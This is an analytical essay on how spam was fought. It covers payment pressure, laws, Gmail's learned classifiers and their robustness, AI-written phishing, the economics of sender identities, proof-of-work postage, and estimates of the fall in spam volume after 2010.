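| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove programmes to change banks, which took time and probably lost them the money held back. The table gives much weaker evidence that complaints stopped sales, because purchases failed almost as often without a complaint. Pharmacy purchases failed less often after a complaint (4 of 32 cases) than without one.

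The case for payment pressure is stronger for counterfeit software. One large manufacturer complained about every programme selling its products and pursued each new account the programmes opened. Many purchases began to fail, and programmes told their affiliates to stop sending customers. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed, but at least two survived by dropping the manufacturer's products and selling other companies' software.

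Pharmacies had more money and faced less thorough complaints. Some replaced brand-name pills with generic ones so brand owners would have no grounds to complain. Others hid the nature of their business from the card networks, and in the last two months of the study nearly 70% of pharmacy payments were labeled with a false category, such as cosmetics or groceries.

Sellers also tried to recognise investigators' orders. Some telephoned new customers, and others demanded a copy of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks produced false positives that drove away real buyers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. At that rate, an order that used to earn $50 earns $5 on average, and a spammer paying $30 per million messages needs six orders per million to break even, instead of 0.6. By 2016, rogue payment companies were also sharing blocklists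 of suspected investigators, according to McCoy (2016).

Pressure on payment processing can't stop spam that sells nothing. Virus Bulletin made this point in 2011, disputing reports that closing three banks would end spam, and the campaigns on Cutwail's servers support it. Sixteen were phishing, which doesn't require a merchant account, and six spread malware, while only two advertised pharmacies.

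### Laws and prosecutions

The main American law on spam, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect in January 2004. It allows unsolicited commercial email but requires accurate headers, a postal address and a working way to opt out, and it penalizes senders who ignore these rules. A company with a known address and something to lose has reason to comply, but someone sending through other people's infected computers is already breaking more serious laws. SpamIt's $92 million in sales all came more than three years after the act took effect. Google later required a similar opt-out from bulk senders and enforced it by refusing mail, which works on senders in any country.

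The affiliate system also made prosecution harder. A programme that leaves the advertising to affiliates is not directly involved in breaking into computers, and an affiliate never handles the pills or the card payments. The people behind Rustock were still at large two weeks after Microsoft seized their servers. Spamhaus assumed that disconnecting McColo had set back any criminal investigation of McColo's customers, because the evidence went offline with the servers.

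Some operators eventually faced prosecution. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, the Russian who ran the Kelihos botnet, and he pleaded guilty in an American court the following year. American authorities began taking control of Kelihos at the time of the arrest, so any fall in its spam can't be credited to the prosecution alone.

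## What content classifiers contributed

Blocklists, sender scores and takedowns stop a great deal of spam without anyone judging its content. But Taylor and colleagues at Google described the fight against spam as "a success story of real-world machine learning" in a 2007 workshop paper. They wrote that Gmail's filters identified the overwhelming majority of spam, and that users rarely felt the need to check their junk folders for wanted mail, which suggested few false positives. That is weak evidence of few false positives, because people who never open the folder don't discover the mistakes in it. The paper gives no error rates, and its description of how the filters worked is more useful than its claims about their accuracy.

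### Rules that a program learns

Engineers wrote some of Gmail's rules by hand, and a learning program inferred others from labelled mail. According to Taylor and colleagues, the program combined features of decision trees, which sort messages through a series of questions, with logistic regression, which gives each feature of a message a weight and turns the total into a probability:

```
probability of spam = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))
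```

Suppose, with invented weights, that a classifier starts every message at a score of −2. A link to a domain first seen today adds 2, and text hidden inside an image adds 1.5. A message with both features scores 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of spam. If the recipient has written to the sender before, the classifier subtracts 4, and the probability drops to 8%. A spammer who respells one word changes only one of the many weights in the sum.

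Gmail's program could use a separate feature for every short sequence of words or characters, in many languages, and could also use text extracted from images. The list of features could be too long for one computer to hold, so Google spread the work over many. The program also set how much each feature counted, which engineers would otherwise have had to guess.

Probabilities let a provider treat dangerous mail more strictly. If losing a wanted message does nine times as much harm as letting an advertisement through, the provider should block only messages that are more than 90% likely to be spam. If letting a phishing message through does as much harm as losing a wanted message, the threshold for suspected phishing should be 50%. Taylor and colleagues suggested a similar difference in thresholds but gave no numbers.

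This supports machine learning but only partly supports analysing message text, because the paper also counts Gmail's sender reputation system as a simple form of learning. Fifteen years later, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) again credited machine learning but named only IP addresses, domains, authentication and user feedback as the signals it used. Kumaran, a Google product manager, was answering questions from bulk senders, including political groups, and may have left out message text to be tactful. Google's other announcements make clear that its filters do examine the text.

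Hearn gave content a smaller role. He said that Gmail used fixed text patterns "only as a last resort" and that its first filter, SpamAssassin, soon proved inadequate. But neither point is strong evidence against a classifier that keeps learning from Gmail's own mail, because fixed patterns do not learn and SpamAssassin was a general-purpose program that Google had not built for its own users.

### How the classifier's verdicts reach the sender's score

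Gmail calculated sender scores partly from its filter's verdicts. Suppose a new domain sends Gmail users 10,000 messages in ten minutes. Even if one recipient in a hundred reports the mail, those 100 reports will arrive over several hours, as people read it. The filter produces a verdict on every message within the ten minutes, so the domain's score can fall before most recipients have seen the mail.

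The same connection can help the spammer. If spam in a new disguise gets past the filter, the 10,000 wrong verdicts give the domain a good score. The domain's next messages are then filtered less strictly until users' reports, which count for more, lower the score. The rest of the system also uses the sender's score as evidence, so a mistake about either the sender or the text can lead to a mistake about the other.

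A provider that switched off its content classifier would therefore lose some of its ability to judge senders.

### Spam that only its content gives away

Some spam, such as the fake invoices sent through GitHub, comes from servers that also send a lot of wanted mail. A receiving company can identify this spam only by something in the message.

Reputation systems also have a gap for senders with no history. The Policy Blocklist covers home connections, but not a newly rented server with a proper DNS name and valid authentication. A classifier trained on other senders' spam can recognise that server's first spam message if it resembles messages users have already reported.

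Targeted fraud leaves even less evidence about the sender. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to transfer money. The message may contain no attachment or link to score, and the criminal may send too few copies to generate a pattern of complaints. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that such conversational attacks made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025.

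Content may be the best evidence a filter has against this mail, but it is often not enough. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 7,000 people at a German university. They report that the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages, some written by people and some by language models. The university had whitelisted the sending server for the live campaign, so this figure presumably comes from a separate test. If the whitelist still applied, the result does not measure the filter's ability to detect phishing.

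The researchers noted that their reused sender names would have exposed the campaign to anyone looking for them. A filter could learn those names after a few reports, but it would have had much less to learn from if each message had come from a different person.

### Resisting a disguise or recovering from it

A filter is robust in the strict sense if it gives a message the same verdict however a spammer rewrites it, as long as readers can still understand it. Gmail's filters did not meet this standard. Taylor and colleagues wrote that the source and content of a concerted campaign could change hourly, and that responding quickly to new campaigns remained a challenge. They wanted the filter to learn continuously from a small number of examples.

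Fast learning can make up for a lack of resistance to disguises. If a campaign runs at a steady rate for a day, a filter that misses every disguise at first but learns each one within ten minutes lets through ten minutes' worth of spam. A filter that stops half of the disguised messages but learns nothing new until the next day lets through twelve hours' worth, or 72 times as much.

Learning from reports works against bulk spam because the spammer has to keep sending after the filter has learned. At the Storm botnet's rate of one sale for every 12.4 million messages, ten minutes of unfiltered sending earns very little. A criminal who needs one accountant to make one transfer may have finished before the first report arrives. Against that attacker, a filter helps only if it can recognize a disguised message without waiting for reports.

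Google also tried to slow spammers' search for new disguises by leaving Gmail's spam score out of message headers. The score would have been useful to people who download their mail to another program, but Taylor and colleagues gave it as an example of information that would also help spammers. A spammer who could see the score could change one phrase at a time and keep the changes that lowered it. Without the score, the spammer learns only whether a test message reached the inbox.

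Extra time helps the filter in the same way. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* describes an earlier Gmail model that delayed fewer than one message in 2,000 to check it more closely for phishing. The models behind it used reputations and compared links with known ones, so this was not purely a test of wording either.

Retraining is also vulnerable, because attackers can supply some of the training data. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a free statistical filter, useless. An attacker can do this by sending spam full of ordinary words. Once the filter has learned from it, those words count against legitimate mail, and the owner may switch the filter off. Nelson and colleagues also showed how an attacker could keep a particular message from reaching a victim,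 and proposed two defences. Bursztein (2018) reported that poisoning at Google was usually an attempt to shift the filter's boundary between good and bad, as in the campaigns of false "not spam" votes.

A filter that learns from users' reports therefore needs controls on the accounts that file them, such as trust scores.

### Later gains at Gmail

According to Bursztein, by 2018 Gmail ran a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier, among others, alongside its reputation system. Google has since announced several improvements with impressive figures, but it is unclear what baseline each figure is measured against.

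In February 2019 Google said that new models built with TensorFlow, its machine learning software, were blocking about 100 million more spam messages a day. According to *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019), the models caught image-based messages, emails with hidden content, and small amounts of spam mixed into legitimate traffic from new domains. The last category sounds like snowshoe sending, which was designed to defeat sender scores.

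According to VentureBeat's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day*, Google had earlier claimed to stop 10 million bad messages a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. Against that total, another 100 million is a gain of about 0.7%. Kumaran also said that the extra spam came from the less than 0.1% that used to get through, but 0.1% of 14.4 billion is only about 14 million. That share could include 100 million messages only if Gmail received at least 100 billion spam messages a day. The figures probably count different things, and Google did not explain what each one counts.

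The best-documented gain came in 2023 from RETVec, a method for turning words into numbers that a classifier can use. Many classifiers split text into fragments from a fixed list, so a misspelled word breaks into fragments that rarely appeared together in the training data. RETVec encodes the word's characters instead. A small model, trained on words from 157 languages with deliberate typing errors, then gives a word and its misspellings similar numbers. A classifier that uses RETVec is harder to evade with misspellings because it can treat "ref1nance" much like "refinance", even if "ref1nance" was not in its training data.

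Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4% and reduced the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *RETVec* that the 38% is the share of spam missed by the old model that the new one caught. The share of all spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points, with the false positive rate held at 0.80%. The 38% and 0.51-point figures imply that the old model missed about 134 of every 10,000 spam messages and the new one about 83.

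In an internal test, a model that Google used to read text caught around 99% of the spam without help from any other layer, which is strong evidence for content classification. However, Google did not describe the test mail, and the model's false positive rate of 0.80% would misplace 8 of every 1,000 wanted messages if the model decided alone.

In the same paper's tests, RETVec reduced the success rate of attacks but did not stop them all. The researchers used small models that sorted news articles by subject, and ran three programs that test a model repeatedly while altering characters in a text to change its answer. The attacks succeeded on 71.3% of the articles that a model using word fragments had sorted correctly, and on 44.8% with RETVec.

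In December 2024 Google said that a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware was blocking 20% more spam "than before". Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, did not specify the baseline. The increase cannot be 20% of all spam sent to Gmail, since Google already claimed to block more than 99.9% of it. Google gave the 99.9% figure in 2019, 2022 and 2024, so it cannot be used to measure what the upgrades added.

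Wen also reported that the model reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports a day as before. This may matter more than the 20%, because how quickly a filter recovers from a new disguise depends on how soon it gets reliable labels, and a program that can check reports in bulk could supply them sooner. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier, despite a surge in email traffic. Google had introduced other protections during the year, so the drop can't be attributed to the language model alone. Wen expected attackers to adjust within weeks and promised that Google would adjust too.

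### Spam written by AI

Spammers can use language models too. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports on work with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who examined unsolicited and malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written the mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used that mail to measure how often their detector mistook human writing for AI output. By April 2025 the detector attributed 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages to AI.

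The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same text, which suggests that spammers were testing what got past filters or attracted clicks. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that better writing makes spam harder to detect. The 51% figure can't confirm this, because the sample contained only mail that Barracuda had already detected.

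In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) prompted GPT-3.5, now an old model, to make spam sound less aggressive while preserving its links. They then ran the rewritten emails through SpamAssassin, once with most of the original headers and once with only a few basic ones.

| | Original headers | Basic headers only |
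|---|---|---|
| Spam caught before rewriting | 1,457 of 2,361 (62%) | 189 of 2,091 (9%) |
| Rewritten messages that got through | 107 of 1,135 (9%) | 101 of 137 (74%) |

Rewriting the spam worked well when the filter had little but the text to go on, and poorly when it could also use the headers. Replacing individual suspicious words hardly worked, succeeding in 6 of 1,457 attempts. But the spam was almost 20 years old, and SpamAssassin's default settings caught very little of it by text alone even before the rewriting. Josten and Weis also did not retrain the filter on the rewritten messages, so they did not measure how much retraining would help it catch them.

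Test results for large providers vary widely. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* used 63 messages written by GPT-4o. Teesside University reports that Gmail let 86% of them through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. Some major filters therefore miss fluent phishing sent in small quantities, but AI authorship may not be the reason. Human-written phishing might have done as well, as it did at the German university.

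The cost of AI text helps to explain who uses it. Josten and Weis paid 0.17 cents per rewritten message. At that price, a spammer who sends each version to 1,000 people would pay $1.70 per million messages, while a separate version for every recipient would cost $1,700. Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $4 per million. Prices may have fallen since, but in 2024 it made sense for an ordinary spammer to buy a few thousand variants, not a million.

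Personalised messages cost even more. Czybik and colleagues searched the web for each target's email address, then had language models summarise the results and write a personalised email, at about 3 cents each. Ten per cent of recipients clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing, so each extra click cost about 50 cents. A visit to Storm's pharmacy was worth only about 13 cents in commission. Personalised mail would therefore lose money selling pills, but it could be very profitable for someone trying to steal a company's passwords. A researcher who wrote to 100 people by hand got 24% to click but took nearly 12 hours, so the main advantage of AI was speed.

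AI-generated variation also weakens defences that look for exact copies. Help Net Security reports that attachments now often have unique fingerprints even when they do the same thing, so sharing lists of known bad files is less useful. A learned classifier is less affected, provided it uses features that stay the same when the wording and the file change.

*PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current detectors still rely too heavily on text that attackers can alter. Its system identifies 40 types of item in a message and examines five kinds of relation between them. A fake invoice might name one company, link to another's domain and ask for replies at a third. A language model can rewrite every sentence of that invoice without changing these relations. The classifier still needs the message's content to find them, but it no longer depends on how the attacker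 words the request.

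## Why sender identities are harder to replace than message text

When receivers learn to recognise a spam campaign, the spammer has to change whatever gave it away. New wording costs almost nothing, but a new address, domain or aged account takes money or time to get, and the spammer loses it when receivers block it. Hearn argued that shared lists of bad addresses worked better than text patterns because each listing destroyed something the spammer had paid for.

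This argument compares the money and effort spammers need to replace an identity with what they need to disguise a message. Filters may still recognise some disguised text, but the argument fails wherever identities are easy to replace or a working disguise is hard to find.

### What an identity has to earn

Suppose an identity costs *c* and sends *n* messages before receivers block it. Each message earns *r* on average and costs *s* to send:

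```
profit = n × (r − s) − c
```

Spamming pays only if *n* × *r* is larger than *c* plus the cost of sending.

Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $4 per million messages, and sending through Cutwail cost roughly $2 per million, which leaves about $2 per million to pay for an identity. The cheap example is a Chinese (.cn) domain name. Spamhaus reported that these sold in bulk for as little as $0.15, a "throw away cost" for criminal gangs. The expensive example is a stolen mail-server login at $6. The table also includes a new wording as an identity, at the 0.17 cents per message that Josten and Weis spent on rewriting with a language model. Every case assumes that the spammer sends 100,000 messages a minute.

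| | New wording (0.17 cents) | Cheap domain (15 cents) | Stolen login ($6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages needed to break even | 850 | 75,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Time needed to break even | half a second | 45 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Result if blocked after 3 minutes | $0.60 profit | $0.45 profit | $5.40 loss |
| Result if blocked after 3 hours | $36.00 profit | $35.85 profit | $30.00 profit |

The first row supports controlling senders. A filter that recognises one wording at a time would have to learn each wording within half a second, while a receiver that blocks stolen logins has half an hour to block each one.

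Fast detection and expensive sender identities can substitute for each other. If receivers take three minutes to block a 15-cent domain, they can make it unprofitable for spammers by blocking it four times as fast, or the registry can do so by charging four times as much. If receivers take three hours, spammers profit even from the $6 login, so a high price does little to make up for slow detection.

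Mail from a respected server is more likely to reach the inbox, but the table uses the same earnings per message for every sender. If that advantage made each message from the stolen login earn ten times as much, the spammer would break even in about 95 seconds instead of 30 minutes, which helps to explain why spammers pay $6 for a login.

The estimated cost of a new wording is also too low if the filter is good. If it blocks 99 of every 100 new wordings immediately, a spammer needs 100 attempts on average to find one that gets through. At 0.17 cents each, those attempts cost 17 cents, slightly more than the cheap domain. The difference in cost between replacing text and replacing an identity therefore depends on how well the filter generalises, and it has probably narrowed as filters have improved.

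Lower domain registration prices seem to increase abuse. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of the domains that criminals register for phishing, examined 73 features that might attract them, including prices, identity checks and how registration companies respond to abuse. Each dollar off the fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and free extras such as web hosting with 88% more phishing. These associations come from a regression, so cheap sellers may also attract criminals for reasons the study did not measure.

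China provided a cruder test in December 2009, when its registry began to require a written application, a business licence and an identity card for every new .cn name. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that spammers moved to Russian names and that Russia was about to adopt a similar rule. The relevant value of *c* is therefore the lowest price anywhere for a name that receivers will still accept. Spamhaus argued that a registry must verify an applicant's papers before the domain starts to work, because a criminal with false papers does not mind losing the domain after the spam has gone out.

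### Free names and distrust of newcomers

Even when new names are free, receivers can discourage senders from switching to them by treating new names badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the harm this does to everyone else.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see each name's past choices.

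If players cannot change their names, they can all cooperate, because anyone who cheats gains one extra point but loses two when the next partner cheats in return as punishment. If players can change names freely, a cheater can keep the extra point and avoid the punishment by returning under a new name.

Cooperation survives if established players cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers put up with it, because a player with a good record then has something to lose by starting again under a new identity. This harms honest newcomers. If new players replace a tenth of the existing ones each round, the average score drops from 1 to about 0.95.

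Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers earn trust. A kinder rule would have everyone trust newcomers until somebody cheats and then cheat forever, but a single mistake would end cooperation permanently. New email domains have to build up volume slowly and face suspicion in their first month. This seems harsh to an honest business, but the theorem suggests that good design cannot remove the harshness altogether while domain names are cheap.

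An entry fee would let receivers trust newcomers at once, but it excludes people who cannot afford it. Suppose a player expects to stay for ten rounds and earn 10 points. A fee of *F* feels like a loss of *F* points to a poor player and *F*/100 points to a rich one. The fee must be at least 100 to stop the rich player from cheating for one extra point and paying the fee again, but the poor player will not pay 100 to earn 10. A successful spammer resembles the rich player. Hearn described the aim as "accounts that are free yet also cost money" for anyone who needs a lot of them.

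Friedman and Resnick's solution was a pseudonym that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity, then signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other people can tell that the holder has no second pseudonym of this kind, but not who the holder is. This removes the need for dues only if the intermediary can tell people apart.

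### Why somebody has to vouch for identities

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that, under realistic conditions, computers can't tell one another apart without a central authority to vouch for their identities.

Without an authority to vouch for identities, a computer can test whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different machines only by setting a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 100 participants. The tests must also happen simultaneously, because otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another. If each puzzle takes the attacker's machine a tenth of a second and newcomers can apply at any time, it can create 864,000 identities in a day.

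Even if new members need recommendations from, for example, three accepted members, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to recommend any number of others.

Douceur's result does not apply to email because email has authorities, though none of them set out to vouch for senders. Internet registries hand out IP addresses, domain registries sell names, and phone companies issue numbers. A provider that limits accounts per phone number relies on the phone company to make numbers scarce. Douceur warned that a seemingly unrelated change to such a system can unintentionally remove the protection. Google later had this problem when internet phone services offered numbers almost free and the price of verified accounts fell.

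### Postage paid in computing time

A different approach, which Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992, is to make each message take more computing time to send. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the time with a number, and keeps changing the number until the hash of the whole string begins with enough zeros. Finding a hash that begins with 20 binary zeros takes about a million attempts, but the recipient can check the result by computing one hash.

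Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, and assumed that spammers controlled a million infected computers. The puzzle would then have to limit each infected computer to 250 messages a day, which means nearly six minutes of work per message.

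An average sender could work within that limit, but many people send more than average. Among about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average in one day. The problem is worse when measured hourly, because an infected machine can solve puzzles all night, while an office worker may want to send 20 messages soon after switching on a computer. By the hourly measure, the scheme would have delayed up to 13% of customers.

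Laurie and Clayton also considered spammers who buy their own machines, and concluded that the puzzle would need to take 43 seconds. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, because they assumed that spammers could charge 0.1 cents per message, or $1,000 per million, which is 250 times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned. At Storm's rate, a machine that costs $1 a day would earn only 35 cents a day if each message took one second. The puzzle would have driven out some competitors and raised that rate, though probably not 250-fold.

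None of these prices affect the calculation for stolen machines, because the owners of the infected computers pay for the work. According to CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that infected machines made the scheme unusable. Clayton later restated the problem in a mailing-list thread, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, saying that a puzzle easy enough for honest senders to solve barely slows spammers, who have more computers.

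CircleID also describes Camp and Liu's attempt to rescue proof-of-work postage by adding reputation. Most machines on the internet send no mail, and one that suddenly starts is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. Requiring more computation from machines without a good record would put the extra work on new senders. Laurie and Clayton expected such hybrids to be complex and fragile.

Hearn objected to charging per message because it would burden wanted bulk mail, such as social network notifications, as much as spam. He preferred charging per identity. A sender would provably destroy some money (bitcoins, in his example) to create an anonymous credential, and could then send any amount of mail under it while its reputation lasted. An honest sender would pay only once, but a spammer would have to buy a new credential after every block.

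### When better filters mean more spam

Researchers have tried to work out when spammers respond to better filters by sending more.

Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008), in *Spam – solutions and their problems*, modelled one spammer who sends several versions of a message to each person, hoping that at least one gets through. The filter stops each version with the same probability, whatever happened to the others. The spammer adds versions as long as the next one is worth its cost. If a message costs a tenth of what it is worth to reach a person, their formula gives these results:

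| Share of messages the filter stops | Versions sent per person | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

A mediocre filter makes things worse for everyone, including the person it protects. A good one reduces the spam that arrives but increases traffic, and a very good one puts the spammer out of business. Doubling the cost of sending lowers the share of messages a filter must stop to put the spammer out of business from a little over 90% to a little over 80%. Eaton and colleagues therefore call filters and prices complements, although more of one reduces the need for the other, as with fast detection and expensive identities.

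Reshef and Solan's *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail* (2005) proves that when many spammers compete, a higher cost per message always reduces the amount of spam sent. Better filters always help the people who have them, but if sending is cheap enough, they can increase the total amount sent and so harm people with worse filters. With the values suggested in their *Analysis of Do-Not-Spam Registry* (2005), including 200 spammers and $2 per million messages, this happens as long as the best filters miss more than 0.8% of spam. The best filters at the time missed about 4%.

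However, the increase in that model is tiny. Their formulas make it proportional to e^(−*x*), where *x* is at least the number of spammers, and e^(−200) is far too small to matter. With so many competitors, spammers keep sending until their costs use up nearly all the money that buyers will spend, and filters hardly change how much buyers will spend. Those values also imply about 2.5 million spam messages per user per year, or about 6,800 a day, whereas Laurie and Clayton estimated about 80 a day. The model supports the weaker claim that better filters need not reduce the amount of spam sent.

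*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* gives another reason why spam volume might rise. Spammers compete for readers' limited attention, and a message that gets past a good filter has a better chance of making a sale because it arrives in an uncluttered inbox. The article suggests raising spammers' costs with large numbers of fake mailboxes that answer spam, so that spammers have to pay to find out which customers are real.

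The benefit of sending several versions of a message depends on how the filter works. In the model of Eaton and colleagues, three versions have three independent chances of getting through. But if all three link to the same shop and the filter scores links, it will stop all three, and the extra versions gain the spammer nothing. Reshef and Solan acknowledged a similar gap in their own model, which leaves out that a spammer who sends more also gives filters more to learn from.

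### Identities that cost the attacker little

The price of a sender identity can deter even a thief who did not pay it, because a thief who uses up a stolen login on spam gives up the $6 that someone else would have paid for it. But infected home computers have been so plentiful that their price could hardly deter anyone.

When *c* is close to zero, spam is profitable however small *n* is, and the only limit is the supply of identities, which can still be tight. In spring 2011, 377,000 infected computers became active each day. If every receiver had blocked each computer after it had sent 1,000 messages, they could have sent 377 million messages a day, roughly 1% of the spam that Symantec counted that spring. The useful measures against stolen identities are therefore those that shorten an identity's life, such as the Policy Blocklist and sign-in checks. Raising the price of new accounts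 does not stop criminals who steal old ones, and may encourage the theft.

IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, raises a similar difficulty. The older system has only about four billion addresses, few enough that they cost money. Under IPv6 a single customer commonly receives 2^64 addresses, about 18 billion billion, and could use a new one for every message. When IPv6's privacy features were still only proposed, Douceur noted that they would undermine systems that treat an address as evidence of a separate machine.

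A receiver can score a customer's whole address range, since the customer has to pay for another one, or rely on the authenticated domain instead. But to score the range, the receiver has to guess how large it is. A guess that is too small leaves the spammer with plenty of unused addresses, and one that is too large blocks mail from neighbouring customers.

### Features the attacker must reuse

Some content is harder to replace than some identities. A sales message needs a working link and a way to take payment, and a shop's bank account was much harder to replace than a 15-cent .cn domain.

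Nothing in the cost model requires *c* to be the price of an identity. It can be the price of any feature that receivers recognise, and *n* is then the number of messages that can carry the feature before they do. Blocking the feature makes spam unprofitable when

```
c / n > r − s
```

More precisely, spam defenses should target whatever the attacker must reuse and cannot easily replace, whether it identifies the sender or is part of the content. A link to an established shop is therefore a better target than a throwaway domain, and a free webmail account that anyone can open in bulk may be a worse target than the message text.

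The principle has two limits. First, honest people may share the feature with spammers, as they do with GitHub's domain, so blocking it would block too much wanted mail.

Some attackers reuse very little. In targeted fraud, a single message may earn thousands of dollars, so the criminal can pay for a new domain, a new account and carefully written text each time. No plausible domain price would deter them. The remaining identifier is the bank account that receives the money, which the mail provider may see only as a number in the text, if at all.

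## How much each defence contributed to the decline of spam

Spammers sent far less email in mid-2011 than a year earlier, and throughout that year only a small share of spam reached readers. These results need separate explanations because the amount of spam sent and the share that reaches readers can change independently.

### How far the volume fell

Nobody sees all of the world's email, so security companies estimate the total from the part that passes through their own systems. Krebs on Security (2013) used Symantec's data to plot a fall from highs of 6 trillion spam messages a month to just under 1 trillion. Most of that fall took about a year. In the table below, the Symantec and Cisco figures come from Krebs on Security (2011), the Microsoft index from eWeek's *Recent Spam Outbreak Hits Pre-Rustock Takedown Levels*, and the Commtouch figures from Microsoft's *Spam levels still lower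 a year after Rustock*.

| Who counted | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 225 billion a day, July 2010 | 25–50 billion a day, mid-2011 | 78–89% |
| Cisco | 300 billion a day, June 2010 | 40 billion a day, June 2011 | 87% |
| Microsoft (index) | 23,000, mid-2010 | 5,000, August 2011 | 78% |
| Commtouch | 150 billion a day, March 2011 | 94 billion a day, early 2012 | 37% |

Symantec, Cisco and Microsoft agree fairly well on how far spam fell, but estimates of its volume differ widely. Just before Microsoft seized Rustock's servers in March 2011, Commtouch estimated about 150 billion spam messages a day and Symantec about 52 billion. Comparing a company's figures with its own earlier ones is safer than comparing them with a rival's. Definitions also vary. For example, M3AAWG's *Email Metrics Report* counts "abusive email", which it defines as messages that seek to exploit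 the recipient.

Spam later increased again. Cisco's *Spam Hits Three Year High Water Mark* reported an average of 50–100 billion messages from June 2013 to January 2014, and peaks above 200 billion in March 2014, the highest level since late 2010. These are almost certainly daily totals, although Cisco called them monthly. 200 billion a month would be under 7 billion a day, far below the 40 billion a day that Cisco had reported for June 2011.

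TechCentral.ie's *Spam is making a major comeback* gives another Cisco series, in messages per second. The rate was 5,000 in 2010 and mostly below 1,500 for the next five years, apart from a brief rise to about 2,000 in 2014. It passed 3,000 in 2016. Since 5,000 a second is only 432 million a day, this series must count a small sample of the world's spam. Its 2016 level was a little over 60% of the 2010 level, whereas SecurityWeek's *Spam Rises Amid Lower Exploit Kit Activity in 2016* cites Composite Blocking List data in which the 2016 level was close to the 2010 record. SecurityWeek attributes the increase to the Necurs botnet.

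Spam's share of all email falls more slowly than its volume. *Spam levels take a nose dive* (Martin, 2011) reports that Symantec's figure for this share dropped from 90% in 2010 to 72.9% in mid-2011, a fall of about a fifth. That is a drop from nine spam messages for every wanted one to 2.7, so if the amount of wanted mail stayed the same, the amount of spam fell by 70%. Grooten (2013), of Virus Bulletin, made the same point on a mailing list about a fall from 80% to 67%, which by the same calculation means that the volume of spam halved.

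Kaspersky (2026) reports that spam made up 44.99% of email traffic in 2025, or about 0.8 spam messages for every wanted one. Symantec's 90% for 2010 is equivalent to nine for every wanted one, so spam fell elevenfold relative to wanted mail. The change in the number of spam messages depends on how much wanted mail has grown since 2010. If wanted mail tripled, spam fell by 73%, and if it grew elevenfold, the amount of spam is about the same as in 2010. The comparison is rough because each company used its own data, and Kaspersky counts phishing and malware as spam.

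### Why spammers sent less

Spam began to decline before Rustock was seized, though the seizure often gets the credit. Terry Zink, a program manager at Microsoft, wrote in a company post that spam had peaked in May 2010 and had declined since. He thought that the loss of Rustock sped up the decline but was not its only cause.

By other counts, the decline began later in 2010. Symantec's estimate peaked in July. At Microsoft's filtering service for businesses, spam levelled off until August and dropped abruptly in September, according to the company's security report for 2010. The drop came just after researchers took down many of Cutwail's control servers. eWeek reports that the number of messages this service blocked fell from more than 90 billion a month to below 60 billion in December. Krebs on Security reported that the security company M86 saw the decline begin in early October, shortly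 after SpamIt closed.

All of these dates are before March 2011. According to Symantec, spam fell from 225 billion messages a day in July 2010 to 52 billion just before the seizure, and to 33 billion a week after it. If Symantec calculated all three figures in the same way, nine tenths of that fall came before the seizure. Commtouch recorded a further drop of 56 billion messages a day over the following year. Rustock had been sending an estimated 30 billion a day, so its loss could explain only about half of that drop.

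Rustock's two-week pause at Christmas 2010 gives a better measure of its importance. Microsoft's service blocked almost 30% fewer messages in the last week of December than in the week before, while in 2009 the difference between the same two weeks was less than 2%. The number rose again after Rustock resumed in January.

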